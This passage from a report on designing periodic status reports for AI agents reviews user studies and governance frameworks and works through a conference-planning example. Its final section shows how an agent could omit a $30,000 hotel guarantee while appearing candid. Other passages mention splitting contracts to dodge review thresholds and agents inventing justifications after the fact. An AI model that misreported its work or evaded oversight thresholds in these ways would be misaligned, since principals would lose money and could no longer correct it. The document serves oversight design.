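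In another job, the agent recorded putting three items in an online food order. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Other participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust the answer anyway. Under the red-flag rule for ratification, a principal who trusted an answer despite such a doubt might have to bear the loss.

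Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the earlier study, used these summaries to judge finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist.

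The checklist also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the checklist's tasks may just have been easier.

The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more useful than the percentages. Several had followed the agent's steps, found them sensible and concluded that the result must be right. The month-two report would make a similar impression, because a competent organiser would also compare hotels, choose one and book it. Nothing in those steps would prompt the head of department to ask about unsold rooms.

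### Faster readers, but no more errors found

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full record with an improved checklist in a new display. The checklist marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one, with about five minutes for each task. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks.

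The researchers report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The intervals below show which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
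| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time per task when the reader caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the reader missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the original display and 37 with the new one. Working back from the paper's averages, readers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The only improvement in accuracy was that readers rejected no right answers with the new display, compared with two with the original. So the new display helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but it didn't help them find more errors.

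With only 12 participants, the study doesn't prove that the display has no effect on accuracy. The interval for correct judgements runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Participants could also use their own browsers, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the two displays.

The result on confidence is the most worrying, because a reader who wrongly accepts a report and feels sure of it has no reason to look again. It is also the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero. But the margin is just 0.01, the result depends on 11 missed errors with each display, and the researchers made several such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. It justifies running a bigger experiment before deciding whether to avoid checklists.

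If the effect is real, the ticks on the checklist are a plausible cause. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met was also ticked. A reader could mistake that tick for a second opinion when it only repeated the agent's claim. A line in a status report reading "Contracts: checked" would have the same weakness if the agent wrote it.

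Readers also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The head of department could add up the month's spending, find that it comes to $18,000, and trust the rest of the report because the total was right.

### A diagram of the agent's steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, got better results with a different kind of display. Their software turns the record of a finished task into a diagram, with a box for each step and lines showing where its data went. A reader can open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed some tasks in an ordinary chat window, which showed the request, a list of completed steps and the final output. For other tasks they had the diagram as well.

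With the diagram, people correctly answered 82% of questions about how the agent had done the work, compared with 57% without it, and recalled 94% of the main steps instead of 78%. They also correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23 in the chat window.

That is a large gain, but every task in the comparison contained an error, so a reader who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The diagram could have improved people's results just by making them more suspicious, without making them any better at telling good work from bad. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided this problem by including tasks that the agent had done correctly. Wu and colleagues' estimate of the gain is also very uncertain. Their statistical model puts the odds of a correct judgement about 14 times higher with the diagram, but the margin of error runs from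 roughly 2 times to 100 times.

The diagram seems to have helped more with some kinds of error than with others. In one task, the request mixed up which news articles should go to a team's chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six readers caught the mistake with the diagram, which showed each group going to the wrong place, compared with one of six in the chat window. In another task, the request left out one of the three book lists the agent should have written. All five readers with the diagram noticed, one of them because a third branch was missing, and four of six noticed without the diagram.

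The diagram was less useful when the agent had screened job applicants and mistaken a fictional place for a location in Europe. Three of six readers caught the mistake with the diagram, and two of six caught it without. The agent had done the steps in the right order but misinterpreted one line in a CV.

The hotel guarantee is more like the CV than the missing list. A diagram of month two would show the agent comparing hotels, choosing one and accepting its terms, all in a sensible order. To notice the $30,000, a reader would have to open the right box and understand the contract clause that contains it.

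How readers checked the agent's output also seemed to matter. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared it with something else, such as the original request, were right in 17 of 23. People chose how to check, so the careful ones may also have been better at the job for other reasons. One participant accepted the CV screening because there were three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

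### A consent form at a third of the length

None of these experiments tested readers on both a long account and a shorter version of it. Medical researchers have made that comparison with consent forms, which explain a study to people deciding whether to join it. The largest such trial, reported in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017), compared two forms for START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. The standard form had 5,927 words and the concise one had 1,821. The concise form also had simpler sentences, less repetition, and more tables and lists, so the trial can't isolate the effect of length.

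The researchers randomly assigned 154 clinics to use one form or the other, and 4,229 people answered questions soon after signing. The main question was how the trial would decide who started treatment early, and the correct answer was by chance, like a coin flip. With the standard form, 82.0% got this right, compared with 80.2% with the concise form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the concise form did 0.75 percentage points better, with an interval from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 7.5 points, so the concise form passed. On the full set of 16 questions, the median score was 13 in both groups.

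Because the trial was large, its finding of no difference is much firmer than one from 12 people. Earlier trials had between 44 and 317 participants, and most took place in simulated settings with healthy volunteers. According to Grady and colleagues, a few of those trials showed that simpler forms significantly improved understanding, but most, like this one, did not.

Shorter forms presumably save time. At 200 words a minute, the standard form takes about half an hour to read and the concise one about nine minutes. But Grady and colleagues don't report how long anyone spent reading, and people given a long form may skim it. The clearest benefit they found is that fewer people considered the concise form too long (10.7%, compared with 19.2% for the standard form).

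The trial is limited in what it can prove about status reports because staff explained the study to people before they signed. At about half the clinics, this usually took an hour or more. Someone who had misread either form could have learned the main points in that conversation, but a head of department who has only the report has nobody to correct her.

The other limitation is that a test can detect the loss of a fact only if it includes a question about that fact. The standard form's section on risks warned that people at home or work might see someone taking HIV medicines and realise that person was infected. The concise form's section, about a third as long, left this out. For someone who had kept the diagnosis secret, it could have been the most important risk. Similarly, a reader could get full marks on questions about the month-two report's speakers, venue and spending without learning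 of the guarantee. It is safer to shorten a report by cutting repetition and long-winded explanations than by cutting facts.

The short form didn't prevent misunderstanding, either. About one person in five in each group signed up without knowing that chance would decide their treatment. At clinics that always sent the form out before the appointment, 86.0% of people answered the main question correctly, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. The gap was still almost six points after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The clinics chose when to send the form, so those that sent it ahead may have been better at explaining things generally. Even so, the department could easily have the report arrive a day or two before the decision.

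### Understanding a report and catching its errors

The consent trial tested whether people understood an accurate document, while the experiments on agents tested the harder task of noticing that something had gone wrong. Readers using Wu and colleagues' diagram could explain most of what the agent had done but still misjudged the result in 35% of sessions. Having the head of department restate the report, as a doctor does in an I-PASS handoff, would therefore show whether she understood it, but not whether it was true.

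People in START understood about as much from the concise consent form as from the standard one, which was more than three times as long. This supports making a report shorter, but it is poor evidence that a long report does no harm, because the trial's main question was about a central feature of the study, which staff had every reason to explain. The guarantee in an agent's report might be one line among sixty, with nobody to point it out, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the decision model's assumption that readers are less likely to notice the guarantee in a longer report. None of these studies tested how often readers find such a line as the report around it grows, so the model's 90% and 60% remain guesses.

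No format in these experiments made readers reliable at catching errors. The best rate was about 65%, with both the early checklist and the diagram, and the rate with the improved checklist was only 13 out of 24. These readers were used to AI agents, knew that their job was to decide whether the work was right, and looked at one short task at a time. A head of department reading about a month's work between meetings would probably catch fewer errors.

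She therefore shouldn't be the only check on whether the report is accurate. Once software or a colleague has checked the list of contracts, she still has to decide for herself whether she is willing to risk $30,000 on the rooms.

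## What each entry should say, with a worked report

Published guidance on AI agents covers permissions, approvals and logs in some detail, but has much less on what an agent should put in a periodic report. The six entries therefore need their own specification, including what belongs on the first page and what can go in an annex.

### What published proposals ask for

The idea of renewal goes back at least to 2023, when *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that agents could periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. It also recommends giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, and says that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. The hotel guarantee does not meet that standard, because the department could review it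 only after the agent had signed. The paper leaves open whether a user should always have to approve a contract.

Chan and colleagues (2024) wanted more "visibility", or information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assessed three ways to get it: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. These would produce plenty of evidence about a month of conference planning, but somebody would still have to pick out the facts that matter to the department.

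OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models behave, requires every task to have an agreed scope with a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The agent also may not acquire resources or start subagents without explicit authorisation. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, expanding permissions and delegating work. This is broader than a status report needs, since it would count every invitation the conference agent sends as a side effect, even though sending invitations is part of its job.

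Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the country's framework as the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the media and technology regulator IMDA, recommends a central catalogue of every agent's identity and permissions. It cites contracts and sales as actions that are hard to reverse, and recommends that a person approve actions that may create liability. It also advises that requests for approval be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. Its advice on oversight covers approvals, alerts and audits, but doesn't specify what a regular report should contain.

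*Station*, a system in which AI agents do scientific research, has a fixed agenda for regular reports. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), each agent tells a supervisor what it has accomplished since their last meeting and what it will pursue until the next. The supervisor keeps a separate record of approved proposals, requests to change direction, renewals and warnings. That record would help with deviations, but the month-two report would satisfy the agenda even though it doesn't mention the guarantee.

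| Proposal | Strongest on | Includes in part | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Intentions, as actions awaiting approval | Resources, commitments and side effects, as actions in the ledger; deviations, through monitoring | Open risks |
| Chan, Bradley and colleagues | No single entry | Resources, commitments and side effects, as logged actions; deviations, through monitoring | Open risks, intentions |
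| OpenAI | Side effects | Resources and intentions, through the agreed scope; commitments, as spending; deviations, as requests to widen the scope | Open risks |
| IMDA | Resources | Commitments and intentions, through approvals; deviations and side effects, through alerts and logs; risks, mainly before deployment | A list of entries for regular reports |
| *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* | Deviations, intentions | None | Resources, commitments, side effects, open risks |

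Commitments are not the strongest part of any of these proposals. They mostly treat a contract as an action for someone to approve beforehand, and pay little attention to the obligations that remain afterwards.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, propose a useful standard for the report as a whole. After a workshop with 30 experts, they concluded that a compliance report must be faithful, current and actionable enough to help someone decide whether to permit, halt or reverse an agent's action. A list of contracts can be faithful and current but not actionable enough if it omits the date by which the department has to act.

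### First page and annex

The first page should contain every fact that could realistically change the decision. Items too small to do that can go in the annex, provided the first page states how many there are and their total. The annex also holds the evidence, such as the hotel's contract and the message accepting it.

The thresholds below are illustrative and suit a $120,000 conference. A principal with a different budget would choose others.

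| Entry | On the first page | Running total | In the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | New holdings; old ones that the agent no longer needs; any that only the agent can give up | Everything the agent holds now | Unchanged permissions |
| Commitments | Any that could cost $1,000 or more, or that have no upper limit | The most the principal could still owe | Smaller ones, until they total $5,000 |
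| Deviations | Every breach of a limit, including failed attempts; delays of more than a week; cost changes of more than 10% | Distance from the original plan | Smaller changes of plan |
| Side effects | Any that an outsider has to put right, or that nobody can | Change since the mandate began | Effects that the agent has already reversed |
| Open risks | An expected loss of $1,000 or more; any possible loss larger than the budget | The worst case if related risks go wrong together | Smaller risks |
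| Intentions | Steps that are costly or impossible to undo | The cost if every step goes ahead | Routine, reversible work |

The annex can hold sensitive information, such as delegates' allergies. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the logs needed for accountability can threaten people's privacy, and suggest giving different readers access to different parts. The head of department needs to see the hotel contract but not 400 people's dietary requirements.

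### Resources

An agent should list everything it holds now, because a permission can outlast its purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures and puts 44 of 695 instances in a category where an old permission spreads to new uses or stays available after conditions have changed. Suppose the department lent the agent a payment card in month one to pay for the venue. The agent has paid but still has the card. A report that listed only new resources would omit it from month two onward.

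Approvals can persist in the same way. IMDA describes a Tencent coding agent whose permission to edit files lasts one session, while its permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A department could easily forget by September that it had granted a permanent permission in May.

For each holding, the report should give its purpose, its expiry date and the name of someone who can revoke it. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that people who let agents use their online accounts must be able to end that access, and that the agent must act as their representative, not as a new owner. The conference agent's ticketing account doesn't meet this standard if only the agent has the password. If the agent left this out, the department would approve the renewal in the mistaken belief that it could stop the agent at any time without losing control of registration.

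Permissions should also specify whose affairs they cover. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a shared calendar, where access does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. Likewise, "access to the department's mailbox" is vague unless it specifies whether the agent may reply in a professor's name.

Software can fill in most of this entry from a catalogue like IMDA's. The agent has to add anything the catalogue omits, such as accounts with outside services. It also has to report any large change in how it uses a resource it already had, like the diversion of processors to cryptocurrency mining.

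### Commitments

The entry for each commitment must name the counterparty and state the most the commitment could cost, the date it becomes binding and the cost of leaving. Promises made without a formal contract, such as an email offering to pay a speaker's airfare, also count as commitments.

If $5,000 of unexpected promises would change the department's terms and the agent signs about five contracts a month, the $1,000 threshold keeps the total of a month's smaller contracts below $5,000. Once the small contracts since the start of the mandate add up to $5,000, the report should list them individually on the first page.

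A clause such as liability for $2 million of fire damage belongs on the report's first page when the agent signs the contract, and again if the terms change. Repeating it every month would take space from risks the department can still reduce.

Some commitments become binding on a set date if nobody acts. Suppose the agent has provisionally reserved a dinner hall, and the booking becomes firm on 20 July unless somebody cancels. A list of signed contracts as of 30 June would omit the booking. If the department renewed the mandate on 3 July and did nothing else, it would owe money for the hall before it received another report.

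*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that agents work freely within an approved mandate but refer commitments beyond it back to their user. That rule would not have required the agent to ask about the hotel, because the mandate allowed bookings. The report may be the principal's first chance to learn of commitments within the mandate. The most serious omission is a commitment that would leave too little money for what the principal is about to approve.

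### Deviations

An entry on a deviation should give what the principal approved, what the agent did, and why. The department approved opening registration on 15 June, and the agent moved it to 13 July. "Registration opens on 13 July" is true, but a reader who had forgotten the earlier date would take it for the original plan.

The comparison should always be with the original plan, including any changes the principal has since approved. If each month's new plan became the standard, an agent could delay registration by a week every month without exceeding the one-week threshold, and be five weeks late by month five.

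An agent should report every breach of an explicit limit, however small, including failed attempts. IMDA describes a payroll agent from the data company Terminal 3 that works within limits set for each monthly pay cycle. Hardware blocks any action beyond those limits and adds it to a tamper-proof record. The conference department's own software could print the number of blocked actions beside the agent's entry.

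The reason for a deviation is harder to verify. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning. The agent should therefore write down its reason when it changes the plan and copy that note into the report. The note may still be wrong, but the agent can't adapt it to how things turned out.

The agent itself may also have changed. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's authority should not automatically survive a relevant change to its model, instructions, tools or memory. If a department renewed an agent's mandate after a good first month and the vendor then replaced the model in June, the evidence from that month is about the old model. The department may want tighter limits until it has seen another month of work.

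### Side effects

To describe what an agent changed, a report needs a *baseline*, an earlier state to compare against. The easiest baseline is a snapshot from the last renewal. For example, on 31 May no university's mail filter treated the department's address as spam, and by 30 June at least 14 did.

A snapshot can make the agent look responsible for damage that had another cause, such as a colleague's mass mailing about a summer school. Comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent would be fairer, but someone has to guess what that was, and an agent making the guess could conclude that most of the damage would have happened anyway. It is better to print the two figures and let the agent list other possible causes beside them. The report should also compare the current figure with the one from the start of the mandate, because an increase of three blocked universities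 a month may never look alarming.

The entry should name the people affected and whoever can undo the damage. OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions they can reverse themselves over those that need work from the user. In this case, the agent can't unblock the address. The university's IT office has to write to the others, and meanwhile professors' ordinary emails may go missing.

If the agent leaves this out, the department could approve a repeat of the harm. The July plan includes another mailing to the same 6,000 people, which looks routine to anyone who doesn't know about the filters.

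### Open risks

The entry for a risk should give its likelihood, its size and the last date on which the principal can act on it. The likelihood should come with its basis, such as last year's bookings. If there is no basis, "unknown" is more useful than an invented percentage. A risk with known odds goes on the first page if its expected loss reaches the $1,000 threshold, as a 10% chance of losing $10,000 does. A risk with unknown odds should go there if the possible loss is large enough to change the decision.

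The report should list risks above the threshold in order of the last date to act on them. If the department can reduce the room block until 15 July and the next report is due on 1 August, this report is the last one before the deadline. Leaving out the date could do as much harm as leaving out the risk, because a head of department who knows about the $30,000 but not the deadline may reasonably wait to see how bookings go.

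Adding up the worst cases one by one can mislead when risks have a common cause. Poor attendance, for example, would leave hotel rooms empty and also waste catering. If the report only listed a modest probability for each risk, readers would not see that one bad month of registrations could trigger them all. The report should therefore also give the combined loss if, for example, only 200 people come.

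### Intentions

This entry lists the steps that renewal will authorise, starting with the hardest to undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A mailing to 6,000 people therefore belongs above a website redesign, even if the redesign takes the agent much longer.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that a request for approval show the action's exact effect and the remaining alternatives. "Finalise catering" omits both, so to let the reader choose, the agent could instead write "Sign an $84,000 catering contract, with half payable if we cancel; catering without a dinner would cost $48,000."

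The department can treat this entry as a limit, so that renewal authorises the listed contracts up to the stated amounts and the agent needs separate approval for any other contract worth $1,000 or more. If the agent forgot to list the catering contract, it would have to stop and ask, so the omission would cause a delay instead of costing $84,000. However, the agent may lose a good price while it waits for an answer.

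If the agent left out an irreversible step that the mandate already allows, the department could not make an informed decision about renewal. Without the limit, the department would have authorised that step just by letting the agent continue.

### Coverage statement and nil returns

The coverage statement should give the gaps in the agent's work, the dates of the report, and the places the agent searched, with counts supplied by software. It should also identify any subagent's work that the agent accepted without checking. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant events happened in a delegated subtask.

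Entries with nothing to report can share one line at the bottom of the page. For the conference, the most valuable of these cover new contracts, subagents, blocked actions and bookings that will become binding before the next report. For each, the agent must be able to answer "could not check" as well as "none".

### Objections

An agent can't report effects it doesn't know about, however the entry is worded, so "Side effects: none" can mean only that the agent found none in the places it looked. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that the record available to a principal can differ from the agent's true state. Shajari similarly points out that a written requirement guarantees nothing if nobody can reliably observe whether the agent meets it.

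People outside the department can fill part of the gap if they can reach a human, though harm that nobody notices would still go unreported. IMDA recommends giving those who deal with an agent a human contact for complaints. The department could put a staff member's address on every invitation and have that person add any complaints to the report, so that including them doesn't depend on the agent.

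Splitting an order can also keep it below a threshold. An agent that wants to avoid scrutiny, or a caterer that wants a quick signature, could divide a $4,500 order into five contracts of $900. This can happen innocently too, since people often buy food, drinks and equipment separately. Totals by supplier would reveal several contracts with the same caterer, and totals by purpose would reveal one job divided among five suppliers.

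Random checks help with the rest. In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos lets an agent resolve simple IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos can correct any errors because all these actions are reversible. A department that sampled its small contracts might find a pattern but might not be able to cancel the contracts.

A fixed list of questions will miss some new kinds of fact. Few principals would have thought to ask whether their agent was exchanging messages with hundreds of others. The report therefore needs one open question: "Is there anything else that could change your principal's decision, including a reason to doubt the goal?" To keep out trivia, the department could limit the answer to two items and make any recurring subject a regular entry. The open question is still weaker than a specific one, because it depends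 on the agent recognising that an unfamiliar fact matters.

The most practical objection is that reports this detailed will tire the reader. A one-page limit helps, as long as the agent may exceed it in a bad month, when there are more material facts than fit. The department should also check whether anyone is reading the reports. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to respond. If the head of department renews the mandate six times in a row without changes, each time in less than a minute, the agent may be excellent, but more likely she has stopped reading. She could then cut entries that have never affected a decision, or review low-risk work less often.

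### A report for month two

The report below covers June, the second month of the mandate. The hotel holds 200 rooms at $150 each, which accounts for the $30,000. The department must decide on renewal by 3 July, and the next report is due on 1 August.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decisions for you | Should we return 100 hotel rooms? The last date is 15 July. Do you want catering with or without a dinner? |
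| Progress | I have booked the venue and the hotel. Eleven speakers have accepted. |
| Money | Budget: $120,000. Spent: $18,000. Could still fall due: $30,000. Free: $72,000, before catering and about $12,000 for sound and printing. |
| Resources | I opened a ticketing account on 12 June. Only I have the password, so please name an administrator. I no longer need the payment card for the venue; the finance office can cancel it. Other permissions are unchanged (annex). |
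| Commitments | Hotel, signed and binding since 3 June: we pay $150 for each of 200 rooms that delegates don't book. Nobody has booked yet. We can return 100 rooms free until 15 July, and none after that. Venue: $16,000, paid, no refund. Small contracts since 1 May: three, $2,000 in total, paid. |
| Deviations | You approved opening registration on 15 June. It will open on 13 July, because the ticketing service has not finished checking our details. |
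| Side effects | Mail filters at 14 or more universities now treat our address as spam; none did on 31 May. Staff emails may go missing. Our IT office can ask for the blocks to be lifted. |
| Open risks | Empty hotel rooms: up to $30,000, chance unknown until registration opens, act by 15 July. Main speaker has no visa: interview on 9 July, choose a replacement by 1 September. |
| Intentions | Sign a catering contract by 20 July: $84,000 with a dinner or $48,000 without; cancelling costs half. Email 6,000 people when registration opens, if the blocks are gone. |
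| Anything else | Several speakers would prefer a workshop for 80 people. |
| Coverage | I searched all sent mail and the action log since 1 May for contracts. Software count: five accepted, five listed. I have not read the hotel's house rules. |
| Nil returns | Subagents: none. Blocked actions: none. Bookings that become binding before 1 August: none. |

From this report, the head of department can see that an $84,000 dinner exceeds the $72,000 available. She might return 100 rooms, choose catering without a dinner and require a signature on future contracts. With those changes, the conference would cost $93,000 if nobody booked a room: $18,000 already spent, $15,000 for the hotel, $48,000 for catering and $12,000 for sound and printing. That would leave $27,000 of the budget.

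### The same report without the guarantee

An agent could leave out the guarantee by changing five lines. Everything else stays the same.

| Entry | Content without the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Decisions for you | Do you want catering with or without a dinner? |
| Money | Budget: $120,000. Spent: $18,000. Left: $102,000, before catering and about $12,000 for sound and printing. |
| Commitments | Venue: $16,000, paid, no refund. Small contracts since 1 May: three, $2,000 in total, paid. |
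| Open risks | Main speaker has no visa: interview on 9 July, choose a replacement by 1 September. |
| Coverage | I searched all sent mail and the action log since 1 May for contracts. I have not read the hotel's house rules. |

This version has no blank entries, so software that checked only for blanks would deliver it. It also discloses a late registration, a spam problem and an unread document, which makes it look candid. A software count of accepted contracts, which this version lacks, would have exposed the omission, because the log contains five and the report lists four.

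Without that count, the head of department would work out that $102,000 covers the $84,000 catering contract and the $12,000 for sound and printing, with $6,000 to spare. She would probably approve the dinner. But the budget would be enough only if delegates booked at least 160 of the 200 rooms. If they booked none, the conference would cost $144,000, which is $24,000 more than the department has.

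She would also approve the new registration date without knowing that it gives delegates only two days to book before the deadline for returning rooms. She would let the agent keep entering contracts without a signature, because she had seen no reason to change that rule. By the next report on 1 August, she could no longer return any rooms, and cancelling the caterer would cost $42,000.
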